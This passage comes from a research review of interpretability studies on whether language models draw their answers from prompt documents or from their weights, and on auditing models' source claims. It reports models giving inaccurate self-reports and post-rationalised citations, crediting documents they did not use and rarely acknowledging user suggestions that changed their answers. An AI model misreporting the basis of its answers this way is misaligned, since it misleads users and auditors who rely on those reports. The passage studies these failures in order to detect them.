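Path patching, which Jin and colleagues used to find memory heads and context heads, holds other components at their original values. Using it when the prompt and the weights give the same answer would require knowing which components copy and which recall on that prompt, and some heads appear to do either depending on the prompt. Holding components fixed can also combine activations that never occur together in ordinary use. Rushing and Nanda still recommend path patching over replacing a component's output everywhere, because it disturbs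 the model less.

### Tracing answers with a good document in the prompt

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a particular component. One example is causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and restores one vector at a time. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of analysis to Llama and Phi models given relevant text in the prompt. They conclude that the models take a "shortcut", relying heavily on the supplied text and very little on their weights.

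*Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) used causal tracing on over 1,200 known facts in Llama 2 and Phi-2, with supporting text written by GPT-4. With the text in the prompt, restoring vectors at the subject's last token had a smaller effect than usual. Recall normally adds information about the subject at that token, so the paper infers "potentially reduced dependence on parametric memory".

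The word "potentially" is justified, because overdetermination can shrink this measure even if recall is unchanged. Consider these invented probabilities for the correct answer, assuming that the model can still copy it from the document after noise has obscured the subject:

| Prompt | Normal run | Noise on the subject | One vector restored | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 90% | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
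| Question and document | 95% | 90% | 94% | 4 points |

The restored vector could carry the same information about France in both rows. With the document in the prompt, the noise lowers the probability by only 5 points, so restoring a vector can recover little. The smaller effect shows that the answer no longer depends on recall, but recall may still be happening.

Both papers also blocked attention between selected words. This has a similar weakness, because blocking attention to the subject may have little effect if the model can get the answer from the document instead. Their measurements of how much each word contributes to the last position through attention are more useful here, because they don't remove anything. The last position received little from the subject in the question and much more from informative words in the supplied text, including the answer itself. This is fairly good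 evidence that the models were copying.

However, a supporting document usually names the subject too. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL could recall a country's capital when it read the country's name in a false statement in the prompt. A model could do the same with a true statement, and measurements taken only at the subject in the question would miss that recall.

Together, the results make it likely that these models mostly copy when a good document is available. But the results are averages over many prompts, so they don't identify the source of any one answer. The two papers also use models and methods too similar for them to confirm each other independently. The second paper leaves models with more than 13 billion parameters to future work.

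### What a probe makes of these answers

A source probe doesn't remove anything, so it might seem better suited to answers that either source could supply. Brink and colleagues tested theirs on SQuAD questions that the model had already answered correctly without the passage, then put the passage back so that both sources were available. The probe labelled 87.1% of these answers as coming from the prompt. They conclude that the models overwhelmingly default to the prompt when both sources are sufficient.

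When the passage contained the right answer in an unrelated context, the probe labelled only about 28% of Llama's answers as copied, so the label seems to depend heavily on whether the passage answers the question. This could be because the model copies from relevant passages, or because the probe detects whether a relevant passage is available.

Checking the 87.1% figure would require knowing the true source of at least some of these answers. Brink and colleagues' method for labeling their training data can't provide this, because it depends on leaving only one source available.

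Error rates from the other tests can't fill the gap. If the probe labels a share *c* of copied answers as copied, and wrongly labels a share *e* of recalled answers as copied, then the true share of copied answers is:

true share = (0.871 − *e*) / (*c* − *e*)

For Llama, the test on ordinary SQuAD questions suggests that *c* is about 0.977. The right value of *e* is unknown, because no test included answers that the model had certainly recalled despite a relevant passage that stated them:

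| Assumed *e* | Basis for the assumption | Implied share of copied answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Result with random passages | 88% |
| 0.28 | Result with the answer in an unrelated passage | 85% |
| 0.80 | Invented: the probe mostly detects a relevant passage | 40% |

These calculations are only illustrative, since the test results may come from different models, but they show that the 87.1% figure could result from very different amounts of copying. The formula also assumes that every answer has one true source, and if the model both copied and recalled "Paris", neither label is right.

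### Detecting whether the model has seen the document before

*The Attribution Blind Spot* also addresses the problem that a model may recall a document's contents from training while appearing to read them from the prompt. The study compares activations with and without the document in the prompt to test whether the difference reveals that the document was in the training data.

For each selected layer ℓ, the method computes one number:

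shift_ℓ = (*h*_ℓ(with document) − *h*_ℓ(without document)) · *v*_ℓ

Here *h*_ℓ is the activation at the prompt's last token, and *v*_ℓ is the direction along which these differences vary most between documents. A classifier then uses the shifts from all selected layers to predict whether the document was in the training data.

The main test used 250 Wikipedia passages per model, half from before March 2017 (which the study treats as seen in training) and half from after February 2018 (treated as unseen). Across nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Methods that used only the probability of the text reached 0.55 to 0.60. Matching the two groups of passages by topic, which the study did for three models, changed the scores by less than 0.06.

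It is doubtful that the classifier detects prior exposure. All the models came out in 2024, and Wikipedia is a common source of training data, so they may have seen many of the supposedly unseen passages. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't verified which documents were in the training data. The passages also differ in date, and matching them by topic doesn't remove that difference, so the classifier could instead be distinguishing older material from newer.

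The paper also reports two different scores for Llama 3.1 8B on what appears to be the same task, 0.778 in its main results and 0.957 elsewhere.

The method also worked on book extracts, with scores of 0.84 to 0.97, but on the MIMIR benchmark it scored between 0.485 and 0.552, no better than chance. The paper attributes this to MIMIR's seen and unseen documents coming from different collections, which mixes up prior exposure with subject matter. That explanation is doubtful, because a classifier can use a difference in subject matter, which should normally make the two groups easier to tell apart. The method may have relied on some difference other than prior exposure between the groups in the earlier datasets, which would explain the drop at least as well.

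Even a perfect detector of prior exposure wouldn't identify the source of an answer. For example, an unfamiliar document can prompt the model to recall something similar from training. The paper acknowledges that its method "does not certify which source an individual generation used". A simpler classifier that used only the model's representation of the document, without comparing two runs, reached an average AUROC of 0.762, versus 0.836 for the full method. Much of the signal may therefore reflect the document itself rather than how the model used it.

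The paper also reports that adding noise to groups of layers made the classifier less accurate, and presents this as causal evidence. But the experiment measured how well the classifier could separate the two groups of documents, not whether the model changed its answers or switched sources.

Knowing that a model had prior exposure doesn't establish the source of its answer, so the paper proposes experiments that force the model to use either the document or its memory. Such experiments would provide reliable labels, but the simplest way to force a model to use one source is to remove the other, and then the answer is no longer available from both.

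## What determines a model's report of where its answer came from?

When a user asks a model where an answer came from, the model's reply is a source report. In the experiments of Afendulev and colleagues, models that answered "Paris" usually attributed the answer to the document if the document said so, and to their own knowledge if the document was about snow. A source report could be accurate without depending on how the model produced the answer. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) therefore require a genuine self-report to match what the model does and to be caused by the process it describes.

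A model could report where its answer came from in three ways. It could re-read the document when the user asks for the source, and check whether the answer is there. It could compare the answer with the knowledge stored in its weights, and attribute "Tokyo" to the document because it would have answered "Paris" without it. Or it could use a trace, which is information about the source left over from computing the answer.

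### The key-value cache

A trace would most likely be stored in the key-value cache. At each position, an attention head computes a key, which helps determine how much later positions attend to it, and a value, which is the information the head passes to those positions. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them for every new token. The model first processes the whole prompt to fill this cache, then generates tokens one at a time, using the cache and adding to it (*Vegas*, 2026).

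By the time a layer computes and caches the key and value for "France" in the question, earlier layers may have added information from the document to that token's representation. "France" therefore has different cached vectors after the Tokyo document than after the sentence about snow. Deleting the document's entries from the cache doesn't remove the document information already stored in the question's entries.

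To test the three mechanisms, Afendulev and colleagues let a model answer, edited part of the cache, and only then asked whether the answer came from the document ("context") or the model's own knowledge ("knowledge"). They started from 155 facts in eight categories, such as capitals, chemical symbols and painters. For each fact, all versions of the document had the same number of tokens, so cached vectors from one run fitted the same positions in another. They tested OLMo-3-7B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with step-by-step thinking switched off in the Qwen models.

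Each mechanism, taken as the whole explanation, predicts a different pattern:

| Edit after the answer | Re-reading predicts | Judging against knowledge predicts | A trace predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "Tokyo": replace the Tokyo document with the one about Ottawa | Report changes | No change | No change | No change |
| Answer "Paris" from memory: replace the Ottawa document with one that says "Paris" | Report changes | No change | No change | No change |
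| Answer "Paris" in two runs: copy the cached question and answer from one to the other | No change | No change | Report changes | Report changes |

### Changing the document after the answer

In all four models, removing or replacing the document never changed the report of where the answer came from. The models quoted the replacement correctly in every eligible run, so they could read it. Removal is a slightly less reliable test, because Qwen3-32B could reconstruct the missing document from its own answer in 26.2% of cases. With longer Wikipedia paragraphs, between 98.4% and 100% of "context" reports stayed the same after these edits.

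Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, found something similar in a different task. The prompt contained an order's status and a rule, for example that a customer can cancel an order only if its status is "pending". Changing only the status's cached vectors had almost no effect on the model's decision, but recomputing everything after the status changed the decision completely. The model had apparently computed the consequence while processing the prompt and stored it at later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks. Li reports that the status field itself contributed under 1% of the decision across four model families, although the paper's figure for Mistral 7B is about 14%.

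When the models in Li's study reasoned step by step before deciding, they went back to the edited field, and changing that field alone was enough to change the decision of an 8-billion-parameter model. A model that reasons before reporting its source might therefore re-read the document. Afendulev and colleagues' experiments don't cover this case, because they took the report directly from the probabilities of the two labels.

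### Transplanting the question and answer

For the third test, Afendulev and colleagues paired runs that had the same question and answer tokens but different documents. They copied the cached keys and values for the question and answer from one run, the donor, into the other, and left the second run's document in place. The second run's report then matched the donor's in every eligible case, in all four models and in both directions. For example, a model whose document contained only the sentence about snow would now report that "Paris" came from the document. Copying between runs with the same kind of document changed nothing. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2% to 100% of reports matched the donor's.

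The unedited runs had already shown that the model doesn't determine its report only by checking the answer against what it knows, because it gave the same answer, "Paris", with different reports. The transplants show where the model stores the information that makes the reports differ.

Much of the trace is in the question's vectors. In three of the models, transplanting only these vectors flipped 75% to 100% of reports, while transplanting only the answer's vectors flipped at most 3%. OLMo-3.1-32B was less consistent. Transplanting only the question's vectors flipped every report from "context" to "knowledge", but only 30% from "knowledge" to "context". So in most of these models, a large part of the trace exists before the model starts writing its answer. That part could still include the choice of source, because the question's section of the cache extends to the last token of the prompt,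 where the model computes the first token of the answer.

Transplanting only the question's vectors also made it possible to test a false answer. Qwen3-8B answered "Tokyo" when its document stated that the capital was Tokyo. After the question's vectors were replaced with those from a run with a neutral document, the model always attributed "Tokyo" to its own knowledge, even though it could still find "Tokyo" in the document in 97.2% of cases. The same edit changed only 25.8% of reports in Qwen3-32B.

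### Which part of the cache carries the report

To isolate the relevant part of the cache, Afendulev and colleagues compared runs in which the document supported the answer with runs in which it was irrelevant. At each layer, they took the difference between the average value vectors, separately for the question and the answer. They then added or subtracted α times this difference after the model had answered. They tested the directions on categories of fact that they had not used to compute them, in the two smaller models only:

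| Document | Intended change | OLMo-3-7B, α = 1 → α = 3 | Qwen3-8B, α = 1 → α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | To "context" | 42.6% → 100% | 4.9% → 100% |
| Neutral sentence | To "context" | 12.8% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| False statement | To "knowledge" | 0% → 100% | 12.5% → 100% |
| True statement | To "knowledge" | 0% → 98.9% | 0% → 100% |

Random directions of the same length flipped at most 1.1% of reports at these strengths. When the researchers checked the edits for irrelevant facts (at α = 2) and false statements (at α = 3), the models could still repeat their answer and quote the document every time, so the edits had not simply garbled the conversation.

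Steering usually failed at α = 1, where the edit is as large as the average natural difference, so the steering results alone leave some doubt about whether the models normally use these directions. A further experiment provides better evidence because it used amounts that occur naturally. It repeated the full transplant but restored the recipient's original amount along each fitted direction in the values, with the same kind of edit that Minder and colleagues used on the residual stream. The keys received a similar edit that kept their length constant. With both edits, the share of reports that flipped fell from 100% to 1.1% in OLMo and to 0% in Qwen. The reverse experiment kept the recipient's cache and copied only the donor's amounts along the fitted directions. This flipped 97.9% of reports in OLMo and 100% in Qwen.

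The fitted directions accounted for only 12% to 16% of the squared difference between the two runs' values and 25% to 36% of the squared difference between their keys. Restoring other directions that accounted for a comparable share still left 100% of reports flipped in OLMo and 94.7% in Qwen. Afendulev and colleagues also computed the fitted directions before any source question, so they didn't choose those directions for their effect on the report. Together, these findings are strong evidence that the report depends on the components along the fitted directions, at least for pairs of supporting and irrelevant documents.

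The same value directions also influence the answer itself. Applying them at α = 2 while the model read the question and answered it switched the source of between 51% and 85% of answers, even though the instructions favoured the original source. The trace is therefore related to the choice of source, but it may not be a record of that choice. A signal that the document answers the question would also make a model more likely to use the document.

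### Does the trace record use or availability?

In the main experiments, the models were supposed to report "context" whenever the document answered the question, so the answer was in the document in exactly the cases where the model was expected to use the document. When the document correctly says "Paris", these experiments cannot distinguish a model that copies the answer from one that recalls "Paris" from its weights, notices that the document agrees, and reports "context".

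Appendix C.8 of the paper describes an attempt to separate the two. The researchers kept the false document and changed the instruction instead. One instruction told the model to follow a relevant document, and the other warned that the document might be wrong and favoured the model's own knowledge. They kept facts for which the model answered "Tokyo" under the first instruction and "Paris" under the second, with matching source reports. The document was the same both times, but the model's choice of source was different. To remove the direct effect of the instructions, they subtracted the same comparison with an irrelevant document:

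*d* = mean[(*V*(false, follow) − *V*(false, doubt)) − (*V*(irrelevant, follow) − *V*(irrelevant, doubt))]

*V* is the average value vector over the answer's tokens. The table compares steering along this direction with steering along the original one, both applied only to the answer's values and at α = 3:

| Document and intended change | OLMo-3-7B, original | OLMo-3-7B, fixed document | Qwen3-8B, original | Qwen3-8B, fixed document |
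|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement, to "knowledge" | 72.1% | 72.1% | 85.2% | 100% |
| True statement, to "knowledge" | 37.5% | 30.7% | 23.9% | 77.3% |
| Irrelevant fact, to "context" | 67.2% | 37.7% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Neutral sentence, to "context" | 62.8% | 23.1% | 0% | 0% |

Random directions flipped no reports. The new direction can't merely encode what the document says, because the same document appears on both sides of the comparison. This makes it more plausible that the trace includes some information about the document's use.

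But the answers also differ between the two sides. "Tokyo" contradicts the model's memorized answer while "Paris" matches it, so the direction could encode whether the answer contradicts memory. Subtracting the irrelevant-document runs doesn't remove this possibility, since the model answers from memory in both of them. The direction could also represent the model's tendency to rely on a relevant document, which would affect which source it uses without recording which one it used. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the comparison leaves the question open. The comparison also covers only selected facts, 48.4% of them for OLMo and 77.9% for Qwen.

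Selection also affects the main results. To study what changes a report, the researchers kept only runs in which both the answer and the original report were as expected. Between 92% and 100% of runs qualified, except for OLMo-3-7B with irrelevant facts, where refusals were the main reason that only 81% to 82% did. The 100% flip rates therefore apply to reports that were originally as expected, and don't measure how accurate source reports are in general. All the results also come from a single wording of the source question.

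Other kinds of self-report may work differently. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that some Claude models refer back to cached computations when they judge whether they intended an earlier output. But *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models can tell when someone else has written part of their response, and don't compute this until just before they report it. So if models store a trace that helps them answer one kind of question, that is weak evidence that they store one for another kind.

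### How accurate are the reports?

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested how accurately larger models report what they relied on. They gave each model questions with a user's suggested answer and told it to end each response by naming any information it had relied on. To determine whether the suggestion had influenced a response, they asked the same question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as non-influential if the model had not originally followed it, or if the model gave the same answer in at least three repeats. They discarded the remaining cases, in which the model had followed the suggestion and gave the same answer in exactly two repeats.

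The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.50, and eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions, but also 65% of non-influential ones.

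In the main test by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3-8B never credited a user's suggestion that had influenced its answer. Afendulev and colleagues could reliably flip the same model's reports, but they tested documents rather than user suggestions, and Zhou and colleagues left the model's thinking on, so the two results don't conflict. They do show that a model can have an internal trace capable of driving its report in one setting and still report badly in another.

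Zhou and colleagues trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the models' own responses, with the final statement corrected to match the labels. This raised balanced accuracy from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Training Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning did not carry over to the final statement that users see, where it scored 0.50, compared with 0.74 in the reasoning.

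The two studies also define a correct report differently. If a supporting document says "Paris" and the model would have answered "Paris" anyway, Afendulev and colleagues expect the model to report "context", but under the removal test of Zhou and colleagues, crediting the document would be an error. Neither label establishes which source the model used, because either one alone would have been enough to produce the answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence of accurate reporting, not of introspection.

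### How a model decides to cite

A citation is also a claim about the source of an answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. When a model answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite, which they call post-rationalisation, the citation may be correct but is unfaithful.

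van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the components that produce citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They told the model to add "[1]" after information from the document and to answer without a citation if the document was irrelevant. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the relevant document said that Kampala was the capital, while the irrelevant one stated a fact about something else. They measured the model's preference for citing as the logit of the opening bracket minus the logit of a full stop, just after the answer. They then patched activations between the two runs and calculated:

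score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the preference for citing.

The decision to cite depended on many attention heads and MLP layers. Corrupting head L15H8 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring any one head typically recovered only 10% to 30% of it. An early MLP layer acted on "Uganda" in the document, and information from that position reached "Uganda" in the question. Patching the vector there could restore or prevent the citation, even though the question's text was identical in both runs. Afendulev and colleagues likewise found that much of the source report depended on vectors at the question's tokens.

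The paper's evidence doesn't establish its conclusion that the model relies heavily on a shallow rule, matching the name in the question with a name in the document. The relevant document both mentioned Uganda and answered the question, while the irrelevant one did neither. The vector at "Uganda" in the question can also draw on the preceding words, "What is the capital of", so it could record that the document gives the capital. A document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital would be a better test.

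van Dort and Heuss also argue that the model may decide whether to cite separately from producing the answer, because the vector at the answer's token was not among the most decisive. However, they also report a cluster of effects at the final answer tokens, and they didn't trace how the model produced the answer. So it remains unclear how much the two processes overlap.

Changing the strength of the components changed the citations. Scaling the outputs of components that promote citing to 1.2 times their normal strength recovered over 90% of missing citations, and scaling those needed for citing to 0.6 times removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On HotpotQA, where answers draw on several documents, strengthening the components by a factor of 1.2 raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

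### Testing for post-rationalised citations

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters. They copied a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation into another document and checked whether the model then cited that document. It cited 12% of the random documents and 57% of the documents it had marked as relevant but not cited before. The researchers didn't measure how often the model would have cited these documents without the added phrase.

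Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added this control and applied the test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their main version works as follows:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends every sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of these sentences to the end of a passage that the model didn't cite for it. The original passage stays in the prompt.
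3. The model answers again. If the sentence that best matches the original now cites the altered passage, they count the citation as unfaithful.

In one case, the model correctly stated that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead.

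The control rate in this version is zero by design, because removing the four words restores the original prompt and the model, which always picks the most probable token, then repeats its original answer. The control matters more when the model had already cited the altered passage for another sentence. Counting any citation of that passage gives a rate of 79% to 90%, but the model had cited all of these passages before the researchers changed anything.

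Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, which other teams had trained from the same model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage:

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
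| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The paper puts the original model's rate of unfaithful citations on Wikipedia-based questions at roughly one in seven. This fits NQ and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. Across all three sets, 145 of 1,123 citations moved, or about one in eight.

The test shows how easily a few matching words can redirect a citation. It doesn't measure how often the model ordinarily cites a passage it didn't use, because a model could rely on the Ledger article the first time and still switch its citation to the cartoon summary later. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, because they prompt the model to answer from the passages and the altered passage contains some of the answer's words. They haven't checked by hand how often this reading applies.

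Reinforcement learning on correct answers didn't make the citations more faithful. Search-R1 and ReSearch showed no significant difference from the original model. R-Search had a higher rate on all four sets, but only the 3.0-percentage-point difference on RAGTruth was significant. The study could reliably detect differences of about 7 points, so it may have missed small improvements. Khan and Bhuyan attribute the result to the reward, which doesn't depend on whether a citation is faithful. They gave every model the same five passages, although the agents had been trained to search for their own, so the agents might cite differently in normal use.

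## Can internal signals audit a model's claim about its source?

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and attributes all of them to the documents in its prompt. Some of these claims may be false because the model recalled the answer from its weights. On current evidence, an auditor who can record the model's activations could use a source probe to decide which claims to investigate, but the probe can't establish where a particular answer came from.

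### The steps of an audit

The audit would have four steps:

1. Record the claim. The auditor saves each answer together with the model's source report or citation.
2. Compute an internal score. Software saves activations while the model answers, and the probe turns them into an estimated probability that the answer came from the weights.
3. Run a causal test on a sample. The auditor changes or removes the document, asks the question again and checks whether the answer changes.
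4. Flag disagreements. If the model credits the document but the probe's estimate exceeds a chosen threshold, the auditor investigates the claim.

The sample for the causal test has to include claims on which the probe and the model agree, because otherwise the audit would miss any error that both make.

An auditor has to ask for the model's claim in the same way each time, because accuracy can change with the set-up. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to identify whether they had generated a word or seen it in the prompt. They always recognised the words they had generated, which were still in the conversation. Accuracy on the other words ranged from 47.9% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to 100% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the same Llama model scored 94.4% in a different conversation format. Much of the variation came from models misreading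 the word rather than misjudging its source.

Computing the internal score requires the model's weights, so an outside auditor who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't do it. It also requires a trained probe. Brink and colleagues note that every model needs its own probe, and that retraining the model often means retraining the probe and generating new training data.

The causal test doesn't require access to the weights, but it can take many runs. Zhou and colleagues used four reruns per source in their tests. At that rate, checking an answer based on five passages would take 20 extra runs. They still recommend reruns as an external audit when the stakes are high, even for models trained to report their sources. *ProvenAI* (2026) likewise argues that an audit trail should show which documents the output was sensitive to, not only which ones the system nominally used.

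### How many flags would be right?

Sensitivity is the share of false claims that the audit flags, and specificity is the share of true claims that it leaves alone. If *s* is the sensitivity, *t* the specificity and π the share of claims that are false, then:

share of flags that are right = *s*π / [*s*π + (1 − *t*)(1 − π)]

For 1,000 claims, this gives:

| False claims | Sensitivity and specificity | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
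|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 95% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 143 (one in seven) | 95% | 136 | 43 | 76% |
| 20 (2%) | 80% | 16 | 196 | 8% |
| 143 (one in seven) | 80% | 114 | 171 | 40% |

When 2% of claims are false, there are 49 true claims for every false one. If an audit catches nearly all the false claims but also flags 5% of the true ones, most of its flags are mistaken.

All the rates in this table are assumptions. The two accuracy levels are similar to the F1 scores that Brink and colleagues report, about 0.95 at best and 0.8 on conflict prompts. Those scores aren't error rates on real claims, because they come from prompts designed to make the source known and because an F1 score depends on how common each label is in the test data. The one-in-seven rate is similar to the share of citations that Khan and Bhuyan could redirect in their test, which doesn't measure how many citations are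 false.

### How often do citations misstate the source?

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) give the most direct estimates in *Cited but Unused*. They gave models 800 questions with five retrieved passages each and asked for answers with citations. They then chose a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the new number, and from memory if it gave the original.

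| Model | Answers from memory | Share of those with a citation | Share of answers from the passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited passages about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages, so checking for a citation barely helps identify an answer's source.

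The percentages in the table depend on how the researchers changed the passages and formatted the prompt. When they moved a date by only 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time. When they moved it by 120 to 200 years, the rate rose to 16.3%, apparently because the model was more likely to reject an implausible date. Using four worked examples in the prompt instead of none raised the rate from 5.4% to 12.6%. An early version of the test left the original number in passage titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates because models could still copy it from there.

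Qwen2.5-14B also gave 140 answers that repeated the false number but said the passage seemed wrong and gave the original number. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the share of the model's answers attributed to memory from 13.3% to 20%. In a blind check of 120 answers from this model, the majority of three annotators agreed with the automatic label 82.8% of the time. Most disagreements involved answers that objected to the passage, which the annotators tended to attribute to memory.

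This test, like any that swaps in a false document, can also be wrong about the original answer, because a model might copy a correct date but answer from memory when the date looks wrong. The range of 1.2% to 15.7% is useful for planning an audit, but the rate of false citations on unaltered documents could be different.

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether they could detect which answers came from memory without changing the passages and asking again. The best methods compared the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages. Their own version of this comparison had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.88, depending on the model. Measuring how much the answer's probability fell when they removed one passage had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67.

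The usual way to verify a citation is to have a separate classifier judge whether the passage supports the claim. In this test, that method scored between 0.45 and 0.55, which is close to chance. The failure is better explained by the classifier's insensitivity to changed numbers than by post-rationalisation, the explanation Abbas and colleagues give. For all 35 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers from memory, the number in the answer was missing from the cited passage, and the classifier didn't detect the mismatch. Post-rationalisation is a good reason to expect support checks to fail on unaltered documents, where a citation chosen to fit the answer will support it, but the cited passages in this test contained the wrong number.

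Even with the better signals, at most 45% of flags were correct. Whether that is good enough depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a false claim is *c* times as bad as wrongly flagging a true one, a flag is worth raising only if its chance of being correct is above 1 / (1 + *c*). If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and flagging did more harm than good on all six models. When a missed false claim counted three times as much, flagging reduced the total harm by 32.1% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by 7.4% or less for the other models and not at all for three of them. By this formula, the flags in the earlier table, of which 8% were correct, would be worth raising only if a missed false claim were more than 12 times as bad as a wrong flag.

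The detector mostly picked up whether Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages. The model could do this for 220 of its answers, and 13.2% of these came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the other 205. But the model followed the altered passage for 191 of the 220, so being able to recall an answer was a poor guide to whether it did. Among the 220, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.651. An audit most needs to be accurate in these cases, because the model could have recalled the answer and the document may state it too.

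Abbas and colleagues conclude that a detector can't get useful information from the model's state while the passages are in the prompt. They base this on output probabilities, which performed close to chance in that condition, and didn't test probes on hidden activations. Brink and colleagues' probe worked moderately well on conflict prompts with the document present, so the conclusion is probably too broad. No one seems to have run both kinds of detector on the same answers.

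### When the report and the probe share a signal

Agreement between the probe and the model's report is weaker evidence for the model's claim if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers usually measure a probe's sensitivity on recalled answers in general, but an auditor needs to catch the ones that the model wrongly attributes to the document. The probe may be more likely to misclassify these answers too.

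Suppose again that 143 of 1,000 claims are false, and that the probe correctly agrees with 80% of the true ones:

| | Probe's errors unrelated to the model's | Probe and report misled by the same signal |
|---|---|---|
| False claims the probe agrees with | 29 of 143 | 114 of 143 |
| True claims the probe agrees with | 686 of 857 | 686 of 857 |
| Share of agreed claims that are false | 4% | 14% |

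If the probe's errors are unrelated to the model's, agreement between them reduces the chance that a claim is false from 14% to 4%. If the same signal misleads both, the probe agrees with 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones, so its agreement leaves that chance at 14%. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that two independent checks had confirmed the claim.

A model's report of its source and a source probe could plausibly rely on the same signal. Afendulev and colleagues used cache transplants to show that the report depends on keys and values stored at the question and answer tokens. The model computes these keys and values from the residual stream at the same tokens, where source probes usually take their input.

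Afendulev and colleagues also steered the residual stream at a single layer while the model was reading the question and answering. This switched 16.3% of OLMo-3-7B's answers and 75.6% of Qwen3-8B's from the document to memory. Steering in the other direction switched 52.3% of OLMo's answers and 98% of Qwen's from memory to the document. A probe on the residual stream could therefore detect information related to both the choice of source and the later report.

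If this shared information indicates only that the document contains the answer, the report and the probe could be wrong in the same cases. Afendulev and colleagues couldn't rule this out. They didn't fit a source probe, and Brink and colleagues didn't ask their models for source reports. No published study appears to compare a source probe with the same model's reports and check both against a causal test, so the degree of overlap is unknown.

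An independent check needs evidence other than the internal state the model produced while answering. Changing the document and asking again provides such evidence, because the result depends on what the model does in a new run. This check also makes errors, for example when the model notices that a changed date is implausible, but they are unlikely to be the same errors the probe makes.

The auditor can also put facts in the prompt that the weights can't contain, such as an invented order number or a price set after training. If the model repeats one, it must have taken it from the prompt. The auditor can use these answers to test the probe and the model's report because their source is known, but they cover only facts the model couldn't have recalled. If a text search shows that a cited passage doesn't contain the number attributed to it, the citation is wrong regardless of the activations.

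A probe trained on the model's own reports would learn to reproduce the model's mistakes, so labels from causal tests would be better. Even with those labels, the probe and the report could depend on the same misleading signal.

### What changes in deployment

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini is the best evidence that activation probes can be useful in a commercial product. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect misuse and tested them on requests related to cyberattacks. Existing designs had trouble when inputs changed from short to long. New designs solved this, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with several turns. Combining probes with a language model prompted to classify the text gave the best accuracy while using little compute. Google has since deployed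 misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

Source probes have a harder task than misuse probes. People can usually label a request as misuse by reading it, so they can collect varied training examples. But when the prompt and the weights support the same answer, reading the text doesn't reveal the source. A second language model that classifies the text would have the same difficulty, so combining it with the probe would help less than it does in misuse detection.

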